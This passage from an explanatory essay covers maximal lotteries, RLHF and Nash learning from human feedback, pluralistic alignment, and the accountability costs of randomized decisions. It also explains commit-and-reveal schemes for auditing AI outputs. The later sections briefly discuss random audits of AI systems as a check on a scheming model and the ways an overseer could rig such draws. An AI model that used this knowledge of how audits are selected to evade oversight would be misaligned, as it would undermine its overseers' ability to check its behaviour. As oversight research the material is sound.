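These differences are called *majority margins*, and they can serve as the payoffs of a game. Two players each pick an answer, and the one whose answer more people prefer wins the margin from the other. The *maximal lottery* is the maximin strategy of this game, meaning the probabilities that make a player's worst average payoff as high as possible. If a player picks the answers with probabilities a, b and c, the average payoffs are

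against A: 30c − 20b

against B: 20a − 10c

against C: 10b − 30a.

The game is the same for both players, so its minimax value is zero, and the best a player can do is keep all three payoffs from being negative. Setting them to zero gives b = 3a and c = 2a. The probabilities must add up to 1, so A gets 1/6, B gets 1/2 and C gets 1/3.

Better roads get half the draws even though only 20 people rank them first. C beats A by a wide margin and loses to B by a narrow one, so the lottery must draw B three times as often as A to keep C from beating it on average. In any cycle of three, an answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

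The size of each majority matters when choosing a lottery. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018), in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, describe a cycle in which 97 of 100 people prefer option a to option b. A lottery that uses only which option wins each comparison picks b a third of the time. A lottery that also uses the margins picks b 4% of the time and c, whose only loss is a narrow one to b, 94% of the time.

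If one answer beats every other, it is a *Condorcet winner*, and the maximal lottery always picks it. On a yes-or-no question, a 51% majority therefore gets its answer every time.

### One score or many comparisons

Developers usually combine preferences through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They first fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y), so that the formula

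P(people prefer y to y′) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

matches people's choices as closely as possible. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with enough data and a separate score for each answer, the fitted scores instead rank answers by their average win rate against the others, as in a voting method called the Borda rule. In the town example, C wins 55% of its comparisons and A and B win 47.5% each. RLHF would therefore favor the library, although 55 of the 100 people prefer better roads.

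The scores also depend on which answers are in the data. Suppose the data contain three wordings of B, and people don't care which wording they get. A's average win rate rises to about 54% and C's falls to 50%, so lower taxes now score highest. The maximal lottery would only split B's 50% chance among the three wordings. But Halpern and colleagues note that adding an answer nearly identical to another can still change the lottery.

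*Nash learning from human feedback* does without the single score. Developers train a preference model that takes two answers and estimates how many people would prefer the first. They then look for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(people prefer π's answer to π′'s answer).

In practice, the language model and versions of itself answer the same request, the preference model compares the answers, and training makes the winning answer more likely. If the model gives C too often, B starts to win more, so training shifts probability toward B. Unlike in training that scores one answer at a time, an answer's reward depends on how often the model gives the others, so repeating one answer is not always best.

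Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the solution is the maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so a real system would fall somewhere between the maximal lottery and the original model's behavior.

### Three experiments with colors

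Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both methods on copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, which had to name a favorite color. They generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated people for each experiment.

| Simulated preferences | Result of RLHF | Result of self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people: red, green, blue; 3 people: blue, red, green | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same people, without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
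| A cycle with equal margins | Always green | Each color about 33% of the time |

In the first experiment, three of the five people rank blue first. But red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and blue only 6, because everyone prefers red to green. Without green, red loses this advantage. In the cycle, all three colors should have the same score, so which one RLHF favored depended on small random differences in training.

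These experiments confirm the theory in a simple setting, with one request and three one-word answers. A model that writes long answers can word the same view in many ways, so it would be much harder to check whether each view appears with the right frequency.

### How often preferences form a cycle

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can agree with the majority on every pair of answers only if there is no cycle. Cycles become more likely as the number of answers grows. With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. With many answers and at least three people who rank them at random, a cycle is almost certain.

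A cycle doesn't always lead to a lottery, because some other answer may beat every answer in it. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, Nash learning randomizes exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that it then uses at least three answers. With n answers and m people, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three people this is 1/√n, so having 100 times as many answers makes a winner about ten times less likely.

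The proof allows some answers to be more popular than others, but only within fixed limits, and it assumes that people form their rankings independently. Real preferences often have more in common. Brandl and colleagues point out that almost all real elections studied had a Condorcet winner. Their simulations with 501 voters produced one 75% of the time with 5 options and 31% of the time with 21. They expect lotteries to be rarer in practice, because such simulations are known to produce too few Condorcet winners.

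Votes on language models also tend to have a clear winner. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that among the models selected from one set of these votes, GPT-4 beat every other model. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle in the site's votes, but it was among lower-ranked models. Both results combine votes on many requests, so they don't rule out cycles among the answers to a single disputed question.

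Some cycles may come from how developers collect the data. Developers often use AI judges in place of people, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) notes that these judges' pairwise choices are frequently inconsistent, especially when the judge is weak. A model trained on such choices could learn to randomize over a disagreement that no group of people has.

### How much satisfaction the lottery guarantees

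Comparisons are a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Suppose a tenth of users value answer X at 1 and Y at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and Y at 0.05. The average value of X is 0.1, more than twice Y's 0.045. But if people with a slight preference choose Y 62% of the time, Y wins 56% of all comparisons. Both RLHF and the maximal lottery would pick Y.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a method achieves. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1, and that someone who values two answers at u and v chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−η(u − v))). The higher η is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more. In the example with X and Y, η is 10.

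Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that the maximal lottery's distortion is at most about η/2 when η is large. With η = 10, it always achieves at least about a fifth of the best possible average. No method that uses only one comparison per person can guarantee more. For large η, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least twice as high. If the trained model also has to stay close to the original one, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η, while Nash learning's guarantee still holds.

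A fifth is a weak guarantee, and RLHF can do better than the lottery in a particular case. If everyone in the town example values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0, always recommending the library is worth 0.55 on average, while the lottery is worth 0.5. Asking each person for more than one comparison may help more than changing the method, because the extra answers can reveal how strongly people feel.

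### Who is in the population

A small change in the mix of voters can greatly change the lottery. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Within each group, every preference is held by 80% to 20%. If 51% of users speak English, the maximal lottery always picks model 1. If 49% do, it picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each, and model 2 only 1% of the time.

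Always picking model 1 serves Spanish speakers badly, because 80% of them prefer model 3. Khalaf and colleagues propose a *robust lottery*, which maximizes its lowest win rate across all groups and opposing models. In this example it picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third, which raises the lowest win rate from 20% to 40%. On votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the maximal lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a robust lottery across language groups used four models. If the system can see which language a user writes in, it can choose separately for each group instead of compromising between them.

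People can also influence the lottery by misstating their preferences. In the town example, the 20 people with the ranking C, B, A could claim to prefer A to B. That would raise A's margin over B from 20 to 60. The probability of C, their first choice, would then rise from 33% to 60%, and the probability of A, their last choice, would fall from 17% to 10%. Brandl and colleagues prove that when there is a Condorcet winner, nobody can gain this way if people judge lotteries by which is more likely to give them the better result.

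### One draw for one user

The lottery's guarantee applies to the average over many draws, but a user who asks about the surplus gets only one draw. The chances below assume that this user is equally likely to be any of the 100 people.

| Method | Gets their first choice | Gets their last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommend C | 45% | 35% |
| Maximal lottery | 31% | 31% |
| Draw in proportion to first choices | 36.5% | 35% |

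Whatever the lottery draws, most people would have preferred another answer. A user who gets the answer "better roads" might reasonably object that 60 of 100 people would rather have lower taxes. Telling the user that the draw was fair doesn't help them decide what the town should do. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) quotes an earlier defense of maximal lotteries that calls them perfectly fair but concedes that the public would first have to be consulted and perhaps educated.

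A lottery that gives each option a chance equal to its share of first choices is random dictatorship applied to people instead of moral theories. Nobody gains by lying about their first choice, but the lottery can override a clear majority. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) gives an example in which three fifths of voters rank option *a* first, one fifth rank *b* first and one fifth rank *c* first. Option *a* loses 40% of the time, although a majority prefers it to both alternatives.

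Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish matching a population's views in this way from covering the range of views and from adapting to a stated perspective. In their example, users ask a model whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Half the population wants a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want no change. A model that samples in proportion would argue for no change in one conversation out of five, and that user might never learn that most people disagree. A model that covers the range would describe all three positions. A model that adapts would put access first for a user who asks it to prioritize people with limited mobility.

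When a user asks for advice, describing the disagreement is usually better than sampling one view, because the user sees all the views and, if the model includes percentages, how common each one is. Models also describe distributions far more accurately than they sample from them. Sampling is dangerous on factual questions, because if 10% of people believe something false, a model that matched the population would assert it 10% of the time.

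The percentages still have to be right. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) estimates them without survey answers by asking a model to respond as members of different demographic groups and weighting the answers by each group's share of the population. This method reduced the error by 8% to 26% compared with an earlier one. However, Wu and Bodhwani warn that accurate totals can hide large errors. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group favor a proposal, a model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall 50% right.

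Adapting to the user can fail in a similar way. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy and a model's usual answers imply 50% support. Moving to 58% when the user belongs to that group is an improvement, but moving to 90% is a stereotype and less accurate than not adapting. Adapting to what users say they want is safer than guessing from who they are. Even then, Halpern and colleagues note that a model that always adapts may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

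Sampling in proportion is more useful when the goal is variety. A researcher who simulates a survey needs answers with realistic frequencies, and a model that helps thousands of writers with story ideas shouldn't give them all the same one. An agent may also need a draw when it acts for a group and can follow only one view, as when it books one restaurant for people whose preferences form a cycle. It could first tell them about the cycle and let them decide whether to accept a draw.

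## What randomizing costs in predictability and accountability

People who let a random draw pick their restaurant know what they agreed to, and a bad result spoils only one evening. Randomizing has more serious drawbacks when an AI system or its overseer uses a draw to make decisions for people who never agreed to it, who depend on the result, or who later want to know why it went against them.

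### What users and testers lose

Suppose a company's AI assistant approves each travel request of a certain kind with 90% probability and otherwise refers it to a manager. A finance department with 10,000 of these requests a year can plan for about 1,000 referrals and will rarely be off by more than 60. An employee whose trip depends on five requests can't predict the outcome as reliably, because the chance that the assistant approves all five is only 0.9⁵, or 59%.

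An assistant that randomizes also treats like cases differently. If two employees submit identical requests, the assistant approves one and refers the other 18% of the time. Jain and colleagues accept such differences when people compete for something scarce, but approving one employee's trip takes nothing from another, so the employee who has to wait has a fair complaint. But a fixed rule guarantees equal treatment only for identical cases. A rule that refers every trip above $2,000 treats a $1,999 trip differently from a $2,001 trip, and a language model that makes no random draw may still answer two wordings of the same request differently.

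Randomizing makes faults slower to find and fix. If a program fails in one run out of 200 on the same input, an engineer needs about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. After the repair, it takes another 600 clean runs to be similarly confident that the fault is gone. If the program stores its seed, the number from which it calculates all its random choices, the engineer can repeat the failing run at once. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that programmers have long used the time of day as the seed. Nobody can repeat such a run without a record of when it started.

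Testers can also miss an action that a randomizing system takes only rarely. If they see no harmful action in 3,000 runs, they can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 0.1% per run. A million uses could still produce up to about 1,000 harmful actions. A deterministic program that behaves well on an input once will do so every time, although testers may learn little from that test about other inputs.

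When a separate program makes the random draw, testers can check what happens after a rare action by replacing the random number with one that selects it, instead of waiting for it to come up. This is harder when the choice depends on the model's own sampling.

### Chance as an excuse and as a cover

Someone who uses a random draw can blame it for a bad result. *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?* cites research showing that people hand decisions to others to avoid responsibility and blame, and describes letting chance decide as a special form of this.

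Suppose an operator reviews a random 5% of an AI agent's commands before they run, and an unreviewed command deletes a customer's records. As with the driverless car that chooses at random, whoever set the probabilities is responsible. Here that is the operator, who left the review of deletions to chance, even if it was bad luck that the draw missed this one.

Someone can also pass off a biased choice as a random one. Kroll and colleagues imagine a decision that depends on a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100. A corrupt official could announce a result based on tails, and nobody could show it was improper, because tails does come up sometimes. Someone who makes draws on a computer can repeat them in secret until the preferred result appears. If that result has a 5% chance each time, 100 attempts are more than 99% likely to produce it.

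Zuckerman (2012), in *TSA pre check fairness and opaque algorithms*, describes this suspicion at US airports, where the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens travelers partly at random. Friends of his who had worked closely with WikiLeaks reported extra screening on almost every trip. If the selection rate were 5%, a traveler would have a one in 160,000 chance of extra screening on four trips in a row. Luck is a poor explanation when this happens to someone who already had reason to expect attention. But if ten million people each took four trips, it would happen to about 60 of them by chance, so finding a few such people afterwards proves little.

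### How people judge a coin toss

*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the first, a young man and an older woman both need the only free intensive care unit after a car crash. The man caused the crash but has more years left to live. Some students compared the reasons for saving each person, while others said what the doctors should do. Two later experiments used the same design with other decisions.

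| Decision | Judged the reasons equally strong | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets intensive care | 59% | 17% |
| Who gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name comes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether to see a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

When a life was at stake, many more students thought the reasons were balanced than were willing to toss a coin. The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

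Support for randomizing also depended on the wording. In another version of the intensive care case, 30% of students would "toss a coin", 67% would "use a random device" and 78% would give both patients "an equal chance". Yet when Keren and Teigen asked which of four random procedures was fairest, students picked the coin most often. They seem to have accepted the principle of equal chances but disliked using a coin toss to decide who lives. A designer who asks the public only about "equal chances" may therefore overestimate support for the actual draw.

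People also want to be sure that there is no better basis for the decision than chance. Keren and Teigen replaced the man and the older woman with two middle-aged women and gave no reason to prefer either. Students who saw only this version rated the acceptability of using a coin at 3.0 out of 10, about the same as in the original case. Students who had just read the original rated it at 5.5, probably because the comparison made it obvious that there was no reason to choose one woman over the other.

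People also found a coin flip more acceptable when they had reason to suspect the decision-maker of favoritism. In the kidney case, the coin flip's average rating rose from 3.7 to about 5.5 when the doctor was a distant relative of one of the patients. A random draw may therefore be easiest to defend where people fear favoritism, as long as they can check that the draw was real.

Judges have been disciplined for deciding by coin flip. Keren and Teigen mention a Michigan judge who flipped a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. The state's supreme court publicly reprimanded the judge for damaging trust in the judiciary. A New York judge who used a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail was also censured, although critics didn't object to the sentence itself. In both cases people expected the judge to give reasons. They may expect the same of an AI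 system that takes over such decisions, but the experiments covered only human doctors and friends.

### Why models vary at temperature zero

Much of the unpredictability that users of language models encounter is unintended. The same request often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always selects the top-scoring token and the answers should be identical.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a 2025 post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Many engineers assumed the order varied because parallel calculations on a chip finish at unpredictable times.

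Thinking Machines Lab found a different main cause, as Willison explains. A server processes requests from several users together, in a batch whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order of the additions, which slightly changes the scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. Even if each token had only a one in 5,000 chance of changing, a 2,000-token answer would stay the same only about two thirds of the time.

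The company released code that makes the calculation independent of batch size. Morph, which sells code-editing models, reports in its article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs without this code and a single output with it. Full determinism required about 34% more computing.

Deterministic computation can also help training. Some reinforcement learning methods assume that the model being updated also produced the answers it learns from. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte explain that small numerical differences break this assumption and can make training unstable, and that deterministic computation makes the assumption true again.

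Like sampling noise, variation caused by server load has none of the benefits of well-chosen probabilities, and it makes faults harder to reproduce.

### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

People can predict how a policy works overall without being able to predict each action taken under it. When an overseer publishes its audit rate but keeps the targets secret, users know how much scrutiny to expect, and outsiders can argue about whether that rate is high enough.

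Developers' published principles also describe policies more than single actions. The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes strict rules as more predictable and their violations as easier to identify, but it relies mainly on good values and judgment. It also calls for Claude to behave consistently whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. A randomized policy can meet that standard if its probabilities are the same in both settings, even though individual actions differ. Testers would have to compare how often each action occurs over many runs to check this.

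Publishing the odds is useful only if people can believe them. An overseer that announces a 20% audit rate could still spare a favored model or single out a user and attribute the choice to chance.

### Committing to a draw and revealing it later

Cryptography can keep a random draw secret until it has served its purpose and then let anyone check it. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* (2012), a blog post by the computer scientist Edward Felten, explains how an airport could do this when searching 5% of travelers at random.

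1. Before the checkpoint opens, the agency picks a secret number R and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. This works like a sealed envelope in public view: nobody can read the number, and the agency can't change it.
2. Officials then roll dice in public to produce a second number, Q.
3. The agency adds the two numbers to get the day's key, K = R + Q.
4. When a traveler with the name N arrives, the agency computes S(K, N). S is a public function that returns "yes" for a random-looking 5% of names, and each key gives a different 5%.
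5. At the end of the day, the agency reveals R. Travelers can check it against the commitment, add Q, and recompute their own result.

Suppose R is 417 and the dice give 256, so the key is 673. An agency that wanted to search a particular person might prefer the key 500. That would require R to be 244, but the agency committed to 417 before anyone rolled the dice. Travelers can't work out the key because they know only the 256. Real keys have to be far longer so that no one can try them all.

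A common way to commit is to publish a *hash* of the secret, a short code that is easy to calculate from the secret but practically impossible to reverse. Once the agency reveals R, anyone can calculate its hash and check it against the published one. The agency can still cheat during the day, but a wronged traveler can prove it afterwards. If the agency refuses to reveal R, people may suspect that it cheated.

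Readers of the post found several gaps. A smuggler could send an accomplice with the same name to see whether that name triggers a search, so N has to be unique and outside the traveler's control. A traveler who wasn't searched could leave and return with a weapon. Searching everyone on a second visit would prevent this, but the agency could then search anyone by claiming that person had already been through. Adding the exact time to the calculation would let staff change the result by waiting a few seconds. Another reader suggested having each traveler roll a 20-sided die in front of a guard. Felten agreed that simpler methods could work at an airport, but he wanted one that also covers other problems.

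An AI overseer could use the same steps to choose which outputs to audit, with a serial number in place of the name. The serial number has to be fixed before the draw, and the overseer needs a new secret key for each period, so that revealing an old one doesn't expose future audits. Outsiders could then confirm that the overseer audited the right outputs without access to the model, because the function needs only the key and the serial numbers. Recomputing a model's own random choices would be harder, because it would require the seed, the model and a calculation that doesn't vary with server load.

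Kroll and colleagues add protections for cases where the rule or the data must stay secret. The decision-maker commits to its rule, the data about a person and the result. It then publishes a *zero-knowledge proof* that applying the rule to the data gives that result, without revealing any of the three. They also warn that a decision-maker who can reorder cases after seeing the random numbers can match favored people with good draws, so it should commit to the order too.

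The US Diversity Visa Lottery gives out 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw and get the same result. Some people suspect that the government favors certain applicants, and winners may face reprisals from people who think they earned the visa by secretly working with the United States. A draw that anyone can check would help winners show that they won by chance.

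Such checks can't show that the odds were fair. If an overseer commits to a rule of auditing one group of users ten times as often as another, every recomputation will confirm that it followed the rule.

### Learning from logged probabilities

Randomizing also helps accountability. If a system logs the probability of each action it takes, its overseer can later estimate how a different policy would have performed. Suppose an AI system can use a fast or a slow method on each of 1,000 tasks, half easy and half hard. It picks the slow method with 10% probability on easy tasks and 90% on hard ones.

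| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with the slow method | 48 of 50 | 270 of 450 |
| Successes with the fast method | 405 of 450 | 20 of 50 |

Overall, the fast method succeeded 85% of the time and the slow one only 64%. But the system used the slow method mostly on hard tasks. To correct for this, the overseer divides each success by the probability of the method that produced it. An easy task that the system solved with the slow method counts as ten, because the system would have used that method on only one easy task in ten. The estimates for using one method on every task are

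slow: (48/0.1 + 270/0.9)/1,000 = 78%

fast: (405/0.9 + 20/0.1)/1,000 = 65%.

The slow method is therefore better on both kinds of task. More generally, if the system took action aᵢ in case xᵢ with probability pᵢ and got the result rᵢ, the estimated average result of another policy π over n cases is

(1/n) × Σ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) × rᵢ/pᵢ,

where π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that π would have taken the same action. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*. The estimate from random reviews of unflagged answers used the same idea.

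If a system always uses the fast method on easy tasks, its log has no evidence of how the slow method performs on them. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because one success from a method chosen with a probability of 0.1% counts as a thousand successes. The log must also contain the true probabilities, which is another reason to have a program outside the model make the random choice.

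### Random selection and official discretion

People often call a choice random even when nobody used a random process to make it. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), a patrolman had stopped a car to check the driver's documents without suspecting any violation. He said he saw the car, wasn't answering any complaints, and "decided to pull them off". According to the U.S. Supreme Court opinion, he wasn't following any standards or procedures for such checks.

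The Court held that the stop violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. But it left states free to develop spot checks that are less intrusive or "do not involve the unconstrained exercise of discretion". It suggested questioning all oncoming traffic at a roadblock as one possibility.

A patrolman who stops whichever car he likes may be acting on a prejudice, and no one can state the odds of being stopped. A draw with published odds removes that discretion, though the ruling didn't decide whether this would be enough. Similarly, a reviewer overseeing an AI system may find more problems by opening whichever conversations look interesting than by drawing them at random. But the reviewer can't use that selection to estimate how common the problems are, or easily show that it was fair.

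### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires *high-risk* AI systems, including many used for hiring and lending, to be able to record events automatically (Article 12). The companies that provide these systems and the organizations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these articles without changing their wording. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments also allow the AI Office to order the operators it supervises to explain their systems and to keep the data needed to check compliance.

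Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organization using the system must provide the explanation, even if a human was involved in the decision. Under the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 86 still applies from August 2, 2026, the general starting date. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much effect the right will have before then.

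The logging articles don't specifically mention random draws, but a decision made by lottery would be hard to explain if the log left out the seed and the probabilities. A useful explanation would tell an applicant how the system placed them in the draw, what their chances were and how to check the result. Telling them only that they lost a random draw would leave out how they came to be in it, which may be the part they most want to challenge.

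### The case for determinism

P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms* quotes a passage in which Felten calls accountability trivial when an algorithm is deterministic and public and all its inputs are known. Anyone can run the algorithm before or after the decision and compare the result, without dice, cryptography or a secret key. If the rule contains a mistake, one complaint can expose it and one correction fixes it for everyone in the same position. A random draw makes all of this harder. Commit-and-reveal restores only some of it, and adds a more complicated process that most people will have to trust experts to check.

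This argument is strongest when nobody can gain by predicting the decision. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that looks for signs of evasion. If it publishes those signs, cheats will avoid them. For the same reason, an overseer that uses a fixed rule to choose which outputs to audit has to keep the rule secret, so outsiders can't run it to check a decision.

An overseer that randomizes can publish everything except the current key. Once it reveals the key, anyone can check every past draw, because the selection function is deterministic given the key. The people and systems subject to the draw still can't know the result in advance. That unpredictability is the purpose of the draw when overseeing a scheming model, but it doesn't help an employee waiting to book a trip.
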